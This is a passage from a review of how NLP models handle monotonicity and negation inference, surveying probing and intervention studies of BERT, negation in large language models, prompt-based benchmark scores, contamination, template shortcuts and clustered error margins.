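Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "at least partially embeds" a theory of lexical entailment (how word meanings include one another) and negation. The evidence supports this for the four groups, where changing the vector has the same effect as changing the stored relation in the algorithm. But the groups contain only 245 of the 2,678 examples, about 9%. The largest has 13 of the dataset's 69 distinct narrower nouns, and they see it as a coherent area of meaning. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that BERT has one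 general way of representing "narrower than". It also tested only the stored relation, not the step that detects "not".

BERT may still use the algorithm on the other 91%. Geiger and colleagues tested only one place in full, BERT may store the relation in different places for different examples, and their search may have missed larger groups. They also swapped whole vectors, but BERT may store the relation in only part of a vector.

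### A perfect match that contained two words

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addressed this last problem. A network can spread one piece of information over many of the numbers in a vector and use each number for several purposes. Its method, distributed alignment search, learns to rotate a vector so that each part of the result corresponds to one step of the algorithm. Researchers can then swap one part without changing the rest.

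They trained a version of BERT until it solved MoNLI perfectly, then examined the marker's 768-dimensional vector. In the ninth layer, 256 dimensions of the rotated vector matched the relation between the nouns and another 256 matched the presence of "not". Every swap had the predicted effect. Without rotation, the best match in any of the three layers they compared was 60%.

They then checked what the part for the relation contained. They could split it into two smaller parts, one for the premise noun and one for the hypothesis noun, and swaps still had the predicted effect 98% of the time. So the vector seems to have held something like "poodle" and "dog" rather than "narrower than". In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match, the same check showed that the representation of "these two are the same" could not be split into the identities of the objects.

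A perfect match with an algorithm therefore doesn't show that a network represents the algorithm's variables abstractly. The match itself should also be treated with caution, because the scores come from the data used to learn the rotation, and distributed alignment search could partly steer even an untrained network if it was large enough relative to its input.

The split into two nouns might also explain why the 2020 groups contained related nouns. If the swapped vector mainly encoded the identity of the hypothesis noun, a swap could make BERT compare unrelated nouns, such as "dogs" and "trees", and the outcome would be hard to predict. This is speculative, since the two experiments examined different layers and positions.

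### Word relations and context direction

The right answer depends on how the nouns are related and on the direction of the context. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) tests separately whether models represent each of these. It fills contexts from MED and HELP with noun pairs, mainly from MoNLI. Some of the resulting sentences are nonsense, but the inferences still have a right answer. For example, someone who has not swum in a person has not swum in an Irishman either. The probes' training and test sets share no contexts or noun pairs.

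The table gives the probes' accuracy and each model's accuracy on the new dataset, NLI-XY. BART, like RoBERTa, is a transformer. On the test set, always guessing the most common label would score about 51% for direction, 40% for the noun relation and 60% for the NLI task.

| Model | Probe for context direction | Probe for noun relation | Score on NLI-XY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI | 59% | 84% | 59.0% |
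| RoBERTa, also trained on HELP | 84% | 76% | 80.7% |
| BART, trained on MultiNLI | 70% | 64% | 60.6% |
| BART, also trained on HELP | 73% | 70% | 79.3% |
| BERT, trained on SNLI | 73% | 51% | 49.1% |
| BERT, also trained on HELP | 73% | 51% | 44.8% |

RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI represented the relation between the nouns well but the direction of the context poorly. A model that got every noun relation right but treated every context as upward would score about 60% on NLI-XY, close to the scores of RoBERTa and BART before HELP. The scores alone can't show whether the models did this or always answered "non-entailment". But Rozanova and colleagues mapped the errors and found that the models trained on MultiNLI consistently followed the noun relation, even in downward contexts.

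They conclude that models with a clearer representation of direction do better on monotonicity tests. RoBERTa fits this pattern, but BART gained 19 points on NLI-XY while its direction probe improved by only 3. BERT's probe found the direction in 73% of cases, but BERT scored below 50% on the task, perhaps because it represented noun relations poorly. In *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021), the group trained models on the separate task of classifying contexts as upward or downward, and reported strong gains on downward inferences.

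Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model uses information by deleting it. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, they trained probes on RoBERTa's final vector and removed the parts that the probes relied on. For RoBERTa with HELP, removing the direction of the context changed the NLI-XY score by 0.1 points, and removing the noun relation changed it by about as little. Removing both raised it by 0.3 points. Removing information about the right answer itself lowered the score by only 1.6 points, so the method evidently left most of the relevant information in place, and the small changes don't show that the model ignores it.

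They then did the opposite, keeping only the parts that the probes had found. Accuracy rose quickly when they kept the parts for the noun relation, but keeping the parts for context direction did not help dramatically more than keeping randomly chosen ones. This is weak evidence either way, because as few as three random dimensions sometimes reached the model's full accuracy.

Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, avoided the problem by changing the input. They changed either the context or the nouns, kept the other fixed, and counted how often the model's answer changed. For example, "You can't live without fruit" does not entail "You can't live without strawberries", but "All fruit study English" entails "All strawberries study English". A good model should change its answer between these two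 pairs, but keep it when the new context has the same direction of monotonicity.

When the nouns changed, RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI changed its answer in 61% of the cases where it should have and 34% of the cases where it shouldn't. When the context changed, it did so about equally often whether or not it should have. Training RoBERTa on three additional general datasets didn't help, whereas training on HELP made it far more sensitive to the context. The lack of sensitivity was therefore due to the kind of training data, not the amount. Training on HELP also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI, scored with two labels, from 94% to 67%.

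### Direction and words like "any"

Language models may learn something about monotonicity direction before any training on inference, from the link between downward contexts and words like "any" and "ever", which linguists call negative polarity items (NPIs). Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, using LSTMs trained to predict the next word in 90 million words of Wikipedia.

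Their test sentences come in pairs such as "A lady rarely ever …" and the ungrammatical "A lady sometimes ever …", and cover nine kinds of context, including adverbs, conditionals and quantifiers. A probe on the vector just before "ever" or a similar word distinguished downward from upward contexts with 97% accuracy. When the researchers left one kind of context out of the probe's training and tested the probe on that kind, accuracy was above 90% for five of the nine kinds, 78% for quantifiers and 66% for superlatives, so the models represent many of these contexts similarly.

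The probe might have detected only that "any" could come next, so Jumelet and colleagues removed every sentence with a word like "any" from the training text and trained new models. The probe still reached 95%. They also trained models after removing these words from only one kind of context at a time. These models still preferred the words in the downward version of that context in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with 72% to 93% before the removal. The models had extended the pattern to contexts where it was missing from their training text.

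Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the models learned which inferences these contexts allow or some other property the contexts share. One reason to doubt that they learned the inferences is that the study counts questions such as "Did the boy ever listen?" as downward, although a question is neither true nor false and so doesn't entail anything in the ordinary sense. The result still makes it plausible that pretraining gives a model a rough category of downward contexts, and that SNLI and MultiNLI then do little to train it to use that category for inference.

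### "Not" inside large language models

Researchers now use interchange interventions on large language models, usually calling the method activation patching. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) notes that newer models do better on negation benchmarks but that their internal mechanisms remain opaque. The two studies below examine how such models choose a word after "not", so they relate only indirectly to monotonicity.

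Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the probability of a correct next word ("mammal") with that of a word that would be correct without "not" ("frog"). The correct word was more probable in 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, and in 92% to 97% of the prompts without "not". Although the scores for negated prompts are close to chance, adding "not" shifted the relative probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, usually too weakly to change which word was more probable.

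Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with "amphibian" regardless of "not". Blocking this attention raised Llama-3.1's score from 50.5% to 67.8%, but they chose the best layer using the same prompts, which probably inflates the gain. A score of 50% can therefore come from a systematic bias as well as from guessing, and distinguishing the two requires a closer look at the model.

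They also found two ways the models process "not". The middle layers promote words that fit the negation (such as "solid" for "not gas") and suppress words for the phrase being negated. The promotion appeared in over 80% of examples and the suppression in over 30%. These figures are generous, because an example counted if another language model found one related word among the top ten in any of several layers.

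In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their answer to the ordinary question ("Madrid") in 37% to 71% of the cases where that answer had been right, averaged for each model. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated it in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer.

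Using patching and distributed alignment search, they traced the behaviour to attention that retrieves "Madrid" less strongly after "not", and to neurons that promote a particular city, such as "Paris". These neurons tend to promote the same city whichever city the question excludes. The models fail when the suppression is too weak or when the promoted city is the excluded answer. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that models mainly build a representation of the negated phrase. The prompts may explain the difference, since "not an amphibian" describes a group of animals, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves almost any city as an answer.

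Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B to shift its preference more when it had been more confident in its original answer. After training, it changed its answer on 96.6% of the negated questions from the training source, up from 58.1%, and on 85.0% of those from five other sources, up from 46.9%. As with BERT on MoNLI, the earlier failures came more from a gap in training than from a limit of the model. But a model can avoid "Madrid" without knowing that "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers". Geiger and colleagues looked inside BERT only after retraining it, so their experiments can't show whether the version that scored 2.2% already responded weakly to "not" but had a stronger tendency that overrode this response.

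## The same tests given as prompts to large language models

Researchers had to train BERT on labelled pairs before they could run any of these tests on it. They can test a large language model with a written instruction followed by a premise and a hypothesis, so a low score is harder to attribute to gaps in SNLI or MultiNLI. However, they have to explain the labels in words and decide whether to include worked examples, whether to let the model reason before it answers, and how to interpret the answer. They also usually can't find out whether the test items were in the model's pretraining data.

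### Scores from 2026

The newest results come from tests that involve monotonicity but do not isolate it. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, by Yosuke Mikami and Hitomi Yanaka, introduced FoNLI, the Japanese dataset that uses monotonicity to produce more "unknown" items. Its 5,737 items concern particles such as "mo" (also) and "shika" (only). GPT-5.2 scored highest of the seven models tested, at 85.1%.

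The monotonicity items have no separate score, but a rough estimate is possible. GPT-5.2 got only 41.5% of the 1,057 presupposition items right, so it must have got about 95% of the others right, and these probably include most of the monotonicity items. "Taro also came" presupposes that someone else came, and so does "It is not the case that Taro also came". Negation reverses ordinary entailments but does not affect presuppositions, so a model that applied polarity rules strictly would wrongly answer "unknown" for the negated sentence.

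*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests longer chains of logic. Each of its 2,880 problems gives some facts and a set of rules, such as "Every student who has passed the exam is eligible to graduate", and the model must decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. Going from "every A is a B" and "every B is a C" to "every A is a C" is an upward replacement in the second argument of "every", so the problems involve monotonicity. But they include every fact needed to solve them, so a model doesn't need outside knowledge, such as the fact that dogs are animals.

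The table shows the scores of four of the models. The last column gives their scores with "false" and "unknown" merged into one label, as in MED, calculated from the reported distribution of answers. Always answering with the merged label would score 66.7%.

| Model | Reasoning | Three labels | Two labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | high | 97.4% | 99.4% |
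| GPT-5.4 | off | 60.3% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | on | 90.9% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | off | 76.2% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 80.0% | 94.8% |

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's score by 37 points with three labels but only about 10 with two. With reasoning off, the model answered "unknown" to 87.7% of the problems whose conclusion was false. It usually identified that the conclusion didn't follow, but not that the premises ruled it out. A monotonicity suite with two labels would not detect this error.

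Reasoning also reduced the effect of irrelevant rules. When Zheng and colleagues added 20 such rules to a problem, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 54.7% with reasoning off, and from 98.1% to 96.4% with it on. On FoNLI, however, an 8-billion-parameter Japanese model trained to reason scored 79.4%, below the 82.9% of its non-reasoning counterpart.

One of DeepSeek's errors came on a problem whose premises included the false statement that every natural number is a multiple of 2. The conclusion was that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The expected answer was "unknown", because neither the conclusion nor its opposite follows from the premises, but DeepSeek reasoned that Mersenne numbers are odd by definition and answered "true". Using a word's meaning counts as a mistake in this benchmark, whereas MED can't be solved without it. A prompt for a monotonicity test therefore has to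 make clear that ordinary word knowledge is allowed.

Smaller models can have the opposite problem with "unknown". *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open-weight models simple problems about negation. If the premise is "John did not visit PlaceA", then "John visited PlaceA" is false and "John visited PlaceB" is unknown. The researchers took the most probable of the letters T, F and U as a model's answer, without having it generate text. Three models scored above 85% on all the tests, but the other four stayed below 60% when the two sentences described different events. Qwen3-8B, the better of the two models studied in detail, scored 98.9% when two irrelevant premises accompanied the relevant one.

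Doan and colleagues propose that the models first check whether the two sentences describe the same event and compare their polarity only if they do. Swapping parts of the models' internal vectors supported this account, though imperfectly. The rule works because the test uses proper names, which are either identical or unrelated. It would fail on monotonicity problems such as "not holding plants" and "not holding flowers". These describe different events, so a model following the rule would answer "unknown", although the first entails the second. Doan and colleagues don't claim that the rule covers such cases, and a near-perfect score on this test is little evidence of how a model would handle them.

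### Answer formats and worked examples

The answer format can change a model's score as much as the difficulty of the question does. In Yanaka and Yamamoto's experiment on which words a negation affects, Qwen3-4B's score ranged from 76.0% to 0% depending on the format, and was 69.8% when it put square brackets around the affected words. A simple baseline rule scored between 55.7% and 56.9% in every format, so the task required much the same information each time, and most of the variation in Qwen3-4B's score came from producing the answer in the required form.

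The prompts contained no instruction, so the model had to infer the task from the worked examples. To study what the model learned from them, Yanaka and Yamamoto summarised the examples as a single internal vector and gave the model this vector instead. They tested only items that the model had solved when given the examples. With the vector, Qwen3-4B still identified the negation word in about 80% of cases, but it was far less successful at finding the words that the negation affects. They suggest applying the same method to polarity in monotonicity inference.

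Worked examples in a prompt can also reveal the answer. Mikami and Yanaka tested FoNLI with no examples, with one example that differed from the test item only in its nouns, verbs and other content words, and with three examples, one for each label, that used the same particle.

| Model | No examples | One near-identical example | One example per label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.1% | 89.9% | 84.9% |
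| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.2% | 88.0% | 80.1% |
| Swallow 3.1 70B (Llama with extra Japanese training) | 70.3% | 97.6% | 81.5% |
| Swallow 3.1 8B | 72.1% | 93.1% | 58.4% |

The near-identical example always has the same label as the test item, because changing the content words leaves the inference unchanged. A model could score 100% by copying the label, so the large gains don't show that the example taught the models anything about the particle. A model can't score 100% this way when given examples with all three labels, and those examples helped some models and harmed others. Monotonicity suites have the same problem, since an example with "no" and an added adjective has the same label as every other item of that form.

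### MED as a prompt in 2023

Large language models did poorly when first tested on monotonicity inference. One test used the monotonicity set from Chen and Gao's Curriculum benchmark. According to its description, the set combines MED, the semantic fragments and 500 new hand-annotated pairs, although the version in the original benchmark is exactly the size of MED. GPT-3 scored about 50%, which is chance, and GPT-3.5 scored about six points higher.

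Adding 4, 8 or 16 worked examples to the prompt made little difference. GPT-3's score went up and down without a trend, and GPT-3.5 gained only 0.4 points. FLAN-T5, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, came close to GPT-3.5 with 16 examples. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, fine-tuned on four general NLI datasets, were also near chance. The examples probably came from HELP, the benchmark's training data for monotonicity, and HELP's odd English may have limited what the models could learn from them.

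Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, sampled 100 entailments and 100 non-entailments from MED. They asked each model to reply in one word whether the second text was true, false or neutral given the first. They gave the models no examples because they wanted to test whether models pick up such inferences from text alone. All the pairs in a group had the same label, so a model could have learned the answer from a few examples without understanding the inference.

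They also had people label the same kind of pairs. MED's developers had filtered out the items that people disagreed on, but had not then had people label the remaining ones. The majority vote of three annotators was right for 89% of the entailments and 94% of the non-entailments. MED is therefore fairly easy for people, but a perfect score is not the right standard for models.

Basmov and colleagues counted "false" as a wrong answer for the non-entailments. MED has only two labels, so both "false" and "neutral" count as correct in the last two columns below.

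| Model | Entailments | Non-entailments, "neutral" only | Non-entailments, "neutral" or "false" | Average with two labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 89% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70% | 56% | 67% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 39% | 88% | 94% | 66.5% |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 21% | 37% | 88% | 54.5% |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 43% | 42% | 63% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 28% | 78% | 51.5% |
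| LLaMA 2 70B | 36% | 35% | 54% | 45% |

With 200 items, the margin of error on each average is about 7 points, so only the two versions of GPT-4 did better than chance. Their averages were almost the same, but the March version tended to answer "neutral" and the June version "true". GPT-4 would therefore seem to have improved greatly in three months if scored only on the entailments, and to have become much worse if scored only on the non-entailments.

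The paper calls its entailments "positive" monotonicity and its non-entailments "negative" monotonicity, terms that are easy to confuse with upward and downward contexts. In MED, 76% of the entailments are in downward contexts. If the sample was random, the entailment column mostly measures downward inference, but the paper doesn't score the two directions separately.

Basmov and colleagues then tried other prompts on the March version of ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT for two paraphrases of the instruction, and in another test they added "Let's think step by step" to the original instruction.

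| Prompt | Entailments right | Non-entailments answered "neutral" | Non-entailments answered "false" | Average with two labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 43% | 42% | 21% | 53% |
| First paraphrase | 68% | 8% | 39% | 57.5% |
| Second paraphrase | 65% | 37% | 21% | 61.5% |
| Original, step by step | 44% | 53% | 8% | 52.5% |

The paraphrases mean the same as the original, but the first one cut the "neutral" answers from 42% to 8%. Part of the problem was probably that ChatGPT confused the labels, since it often called a hypothesis false when it merely did not follow from the premise. Reasoning step by step reduced that confusion, which is why it appears to improve the non-entailment score by 11 points. But it did not make the model better at telling entailments from non-entailments, and the average with only those two labels was slightly lower than before.

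The written reasoning was also a poor guide to the answer. The researchers read 55 explanations from across their test sets. In about half, both the explanation and the answer were wrong. In 24%, both were right, and in another 24%, a wrong explanation led to a right answer. The researchers agree that one answer marked wrong makes sense in ordinary English. The premise was "I don't eat chicken skin" and the hypothesis was "I don't eat chicken skin at any cost". The expected answer was entailment, because "not" puts the verb phrase in a downward position. ChatGPT answered "neutral", explaining that "at any cost" meant the speaker would go to great lengths to avoid chicken skin.

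Putting the premise inside a longer sentence also changed the answers. "I think she planted blue and purple pansies" doesn't entail that she planted pansies, because the speaker may be wrong. When premises from the entailment pairs were embedded this way, the June version of GPT-4 still answered "true" 44% of the time, compared with 1% for people. Phrases like "They are aware that" should leave the answer unchanged, but they made the March version of ChatGPT more likely to answer "true" to non-entailments (53% instead of 37%).

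Basmov and colleagues concluded that large language models do not learn entailment "naturally" and expected this to hold beyond the models they tested. But GPT-4 already scored above chance, and the QMFOL results show how much reasoning modes have since changed performance on a related kind of problem. The 2023 scores therefore can't replace a test of current models.

### "Few" and "most" in larger models

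Many language abilities improve as models grow, so a report that larger models were worse with "few" attracted attention. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Rarely a problem?*, tested 22 models of up to 175 billion parameters on 960 sentences from two experiments on human readers. The sentences come in groups such as:

- Most postmen carry mail / oil.
- Few postmen carry mail / oil.

They didn't ask the models any questions. For each sentence they computed the surprisal of the last word, which is high when the model finds the word unlikely:

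S(w) = −log p(w | the words before it)

A model counted as right if it gave "mail" a higher probability than "oil" after "most", and the reverse after "few". Larger models did better after "most" and worse after "few". Models got both right for the same sentence frame in at most 5% of cases. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at predicting what postmen usually carry, and that this outweighs the effect of the quantifier. People's brain responses while reading show a similar pattern, although people judge the sentences differently when they have time to think.

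"Few postmen carry mail" may be the start of a sensible sentence, such as "Few postmen carry mail on Sundays", so Michaelov and Bergen repeated the test with a full stop after the last word. The general result was the same, but the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models did slightly better than the next largest.

Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed the same probabilities and argued that the scoring was flawed. When he removed the quantifier and compared "Postmen carry mail" with "Postmen carry oil", the curves looked almost identical. The original score had therefore measured how typical each word was. It also treated "oil" as the right word to follow "few", though "fish" would fit just as well.

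Gupta instead keeps the last word fixed and changes what comes before it. The table shows the criterion for "mail" in each test. For "oil", the criteria in his tests are reversed.

| Test | A model is right if | Trend as models grow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michaelov and Bergen, "few" | "oil" is likelier than "mail" after "few postmen carry" | worse |
| Gupta, "most" against "few" | "mail" is likelier after "most" than after "few" | better, up to about 61% |
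| Gupta, "few" against no quantifier | "mail" is less likely after "few" than without it | better |
| Gupta, "most" against no quantifier | "mail" is likelier after "most" than without it | worse |

Gupta's reanalysis no longer shows a decline for "few" but shows a new one for "most". The objection to the original scoring is convincing, because a measure that gives the same result without the quantifier can't be measuring the quantifier's effect. The new decline is less convincing, because a larger model could fail this test without misunderstanding "most". "Postmen carry mail" already means that postmen generally do, so adding "most" barely changes the meaning, and there is little reason to expect it to make "mail" likelier.

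Even the best result, about 61% where chance is 50%, is weak evidence that the models took the quantifier into account. These tests also don't involve inference, whereas BERT's errors on MED came from treating "few" like "a few" when deciding what follows from a sentence. A model could learn that "few" makes "mail" less likely without learning that "few" is downward in its second argument. Both papers tested models that are several years old, so neither shows how current models handle the two words.

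### Test items in the training data

The FraCaS problems and their answers have been public since 1996, and those of MED since 2019, so training data drawn from much of the web may include them. Zheng and colleagues raise the same concern about older logic benchmarks generated by programs from templates. The suites also keep reappearing in new collections. *COLE* (2025), a benchmark for French, includes FraCaS and an automatic French translation of GQNLI, an English dataset about quantifiers such as "few" and "all". A translated item keeps the same answer, so a model that memorized the English version may still benefit.

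Contamination can raise a model's score on a public suite, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. A near-perfect score on MED today would therefore need a check against unseen items. Low scores are unlikely to result from contamination, so it gives little reason to dismiss the chance-level results of 2023.

Recent benchmarks try to avoid the problem by creating new items. Zheng and colleagues generated the logic of each problem with a program and used DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning enabled, to turn it into English. The model then translated the English back into logic, and a theorem prover checked that the answer had stayed the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also tested on these problems, and its own phrasing may have been easier for it, but it still scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. FoNLI has a similar weakness, since GPT-5.1 wrote many of its variants and the closely related GPT-5.2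 had the top score.

This remedy suits monotonicity suites because a grammar like the one that generated the semantic fragments can produce new pairs with computed labels for every new model. The exact sentences would then be unlikely to appear in the training data, but the pairs would still follow the same patterns as the published ones.

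## What small vocabularies and fixed templates leave untested

A generator can produce new sentences for every model, but they all use the same word lists, sentence patterns and assumptions about meaning. The table compares the main suites on these points. The vocabulary figure for the systematicity splits was counted from the published word lists, with singular and plural forms treated as one word.

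| Suite | Pairs | Vocabulary | Operators | Deepest nesting | Source of labels | Withheld from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FraCaS (quantifiers) | 80 problems | small | 16 determiners | little | experts | no training set |
| GLUE (monotonicity) | 93 | open | open | open | experts | no training set |
| Multiply quantified data | 520,000 | about 600 invented words | 4 quantifiers, "does not" | 2 quantifiers and a negation | theorem prover | combinations of phrases |
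| Monotonicity fragments | 10,000 | 119 | 14 quantifiers, "not", "without" | 3 relative clauses | polarity rules | nouns and verbs, in one extra set |
| HELP | 36,000 | about 15,000 | 17 listed words, including "if" | open | polarity rules | is itself training data |
| MED | 5,382 | 4,023 | open | open | polarity rules and crowdworkers, or linguists | no training set |
| Systematicity splits | 320,000 | about 80 | 8 quantifiers | 4 relative clauses | polarity rules, checked by a prover | combinations and depths |
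| MoNLI | 2,678 | 69 distinct narrower nouns | "not" | none | WordNet, by hand | nouns |

The largest suites have some of the smallest vocabularies. Even a wide vocabulary can consist mostly of familiar words. Yanaka and colleagues found that 95% of MED's words also occur in MultiNLI.

### A rule that ignores grammar

The simplest pairs in the systematicity splits have one quantifier, as in "No dogs ran" and "No small dogs ran". A program can solve most of them by looking only at the opening quantifier and at which sentence is longer:

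- If the sentences open with "some", "a few", "at least three" or "more than three", answer "entailment" when the hypothesis is shorter.
- If they open with "no", "few", "at most three" or "less than three", answer "entailment" when the hypothesis is longer.
- Otherwise, answer "non-entailment".

The word lists that Yanaka and colleagues published allow 38 changes to each premise. A rule that treats the longer phrase as the narrower one, and guesses when the lengths are equal, would score about 82% on them. It is always right on the 29 changes where the narrower phrase is longer ("small dogs", "ran quickly"). It is right half the time on the four that replace a specific noun with a general one such as "animal", because the lengths are equal. It is always wrong on the five that add "or", which makes a phrase longer but broader. Adding a list of the four general nouns and an exception for "or"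 would raise the score to 100%.

The rule depends on the choice of quantifiers, since each of the eight has the same direction in both arguments. "Every" has a different direction in each argument. "Every dog ran" entails "Every small dog ran" but not "Every dog ran quickly", although both hypotheses are longer than the premise and open with the same word. A suite that includes "every" therefore requires a model to identify which argument has changed.

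Nesting also defeats the rule. "Some puppies which chased no cats ran" entails "Some puppies which chased no small cats ran", but the rule sees "some" and a longer hypothesis and answers "non-entailment". A second shortcut gets this pair right. It counts the downward quantifiers anywhere in the sentence and treats an odd number like "no" and an even number like "some". This works, without any parsing, on all the nested examples that the paper gives, because the changed noun is always under every quantifier in the sentence. It fails when the change is nearer the top:

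- Premise: "Some dogs which chased no cats ran."
- Hypothesis: "Some small dogs which chased no cats ran."

The count is one, so the shortcut gives "entailment". That label is wrong because "dogs" is in the scope of "some" only, and the dogs that ran may all have been large.

BERT evidently didn't learn the counting shortcut, because the shortcut works at any depth and BERT scored close to chance on examples two levels deeper than its training data. The shortcut therefore doesn't explain BERT's failures. It would matter if a later model scored 100%, because the model could have done so with a rule that ignores sentence structure.

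MoNLI has a similar gap. The three-step program that Geiger and colleagues looked for inside BERT checks only whether "not" is present, which is enough for MoNLI. Given "The children who are not sitting are holding flowers" and "The children who are not sitting are holding plants", the program would reverse the relation and answer "neutral", although the first sentence entails the second.

Hypothesis-only baselines can't detect these rules because the rules compare the premise with the hypothesis. Researchers would have to write the rules down and report the rules' scores next to the models' scores.

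### Thousands of pairs from a few patterns

The usual margin of error is too narrow for pairs that share a template or a noun, because they tend to succeed or fail together. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey statistics for this problem, Kish's design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of items in a group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of DEFF.

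The usual formula, which treats test pairs as independent, gives a margin of ±4 points for BERT's 90.0% on MoNLI's 200 test pairs. But those pairs share six nouns, and results on pairs with the same noun may be correlated. Some nouns have far more pairs than others, so m, the number of pairs per noun, has to be an average weighted by size, which is 64 here. With a modest correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect (DEFF) is 7.3 and the margin grows to ±11 points.

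Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that needs no guess about ρ, because it uses the actual results in each group. Geiger and colleagues don't report BERT's 20 errors by noun, but the formula shows how much their distribution could matter:

| Where the 20 errors fall | 95% margin |
| --- | --- |
| spread evenly over the nouns | about ±4 points (usual formula) |
| all on "dog" | ±13 points |
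| all on "ball" | ±20 points |

Resampling gives a similar result. The usual method draws single items at random, with replacement, and recomputes the score many times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can draw whole groups of items instead. Suppose all the errors are on "ball", and each round draws six nouns. In a third of the rounds, "ball" doesn't come up and the score is 100%. In others it comes up several times and the score falls. The middle 95% of the scores range from 50% to 100%.

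Even these intervals are rough, and no formula can make up for having only six nouns. According to *GYROval*, formulas of this kind understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on small test sets, identifies no ready-made conventional method for its clustered data and instead uses a Bayesian model in which each task has its own accuracy.

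The same problem affects templates. When Feng and colleagues reran the smallest systematicity split, they tested models on 9,112 pairs, for which the usual margin of error at a score of 50% is ±1 point. But the pairs follow only 84 patterns, made from 42 combinations of quantifier and replacement, each in two orders. If a model's answer depended only on the pattern, the margin would be ±11 points. If answers within a pattern had a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, it would be about ±3.5 points.

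Real test sets fall between the extremes. Miller compared clustered and ordinary margins on three of them using real model results. The clustered margin was 1.1 times as large for one reading-comprehension test, 3 times as large for another, and 1.9 times as large for MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Filling a template with new words changes some answers. Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, cite earlier work in which changing only the names and numbers in templated problems lowered scores significantly.

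The right margin depends on the claim. The narrow one is enough for a claim about how BERT does on further output from the same generator. For a claim about downward contexts in English, the templates are the relevant sample, so the wider margin applies. But the researchers chose the templates by hand, so even that margin covers only templates like the ones they wrote.

### Operators, readings and situations outside the templates

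To set monotonicity, the suites built from grammars use only determiners, "not" and, in the fragments, "without". MED's longer list of examples also includes verbs such as "deny", adverbs such as "hardly", nouns such as "lack of", and conditionals. Even that list omits "before", although "She left before anyone ate" entails "She left before anyone ate dessert". The survey by AL Jallad and colleagues found no standard list of the phenomena that diagnostic sets should cover, so each suite in effect has its own definition of monotonicity reasoning.

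A model that does well on some operators may still fail on others. Training on HELP greatly improved BERT on MED's downward pairs overall, but on the 120 with conditionals its score rose only from 15.8% to 20.0%, although HELP includes sentences with "if". The gain from HELP also varied with the source of the pairs. BERT's score rose from 40.9% to 74.3% on MED's crowdsourced pairs, but only from 56.6% to 63.3% on the pairs from linguistics papers and the two older suites.

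Templates also leave out ambiguity. "Every student did not pass" can mean that no student passed or that not all of them did. On the first reading, "student" is in a downward position and the sentence entails "Every new student did not pass". On the second, "student" is in an upward position and the inference fails, because the students who did not pass may all be old ones. In the multiply quantified data, Geiger and colleagues removed this ambiguity by letting each operator apply to everything after it, so only the first reading exists. A model trained on those data therefore never has to choose between readings, as a person reading English often must.

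The suites also barely cover time. The systematicity grammar puts every verb in the past tense. Another gap involves "when", which can mean "whenever" or refer to one occasion. "When it rains, the match is cancelled" entails "When it rains heavily, the match is cancelled". "When she came back from the trip, she bought a gift" doesn't entail "When she came back from the trip to Paris, she bought a gift", because the trip may have been to Rome. In MED, the conditional tag applies only to sentences where "when" could be replaced by "if".

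Context can restrict a quantifier even when no word in the sentence marks the restriction. A party host who says "Everyone danced" probably means the guests. Waiters are people, so a polarity rule derives "Every waiter danced", which the host didn't mean. These suites present each pair without context, so they don't test whether a model recognizes such restrictions.

### Labels that speakers dispute

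A computed label is correct for the meanings that the designers gave to the words. For some words, ordinary speakers may use other meanings:

| Premise and hypothesis | Label by the rule | A situation in which speakers may disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few students smoke. Few chemistry students smoke. | entailment | Ten of 200 students smoke, and all ten are among the 12 chemistry students. |
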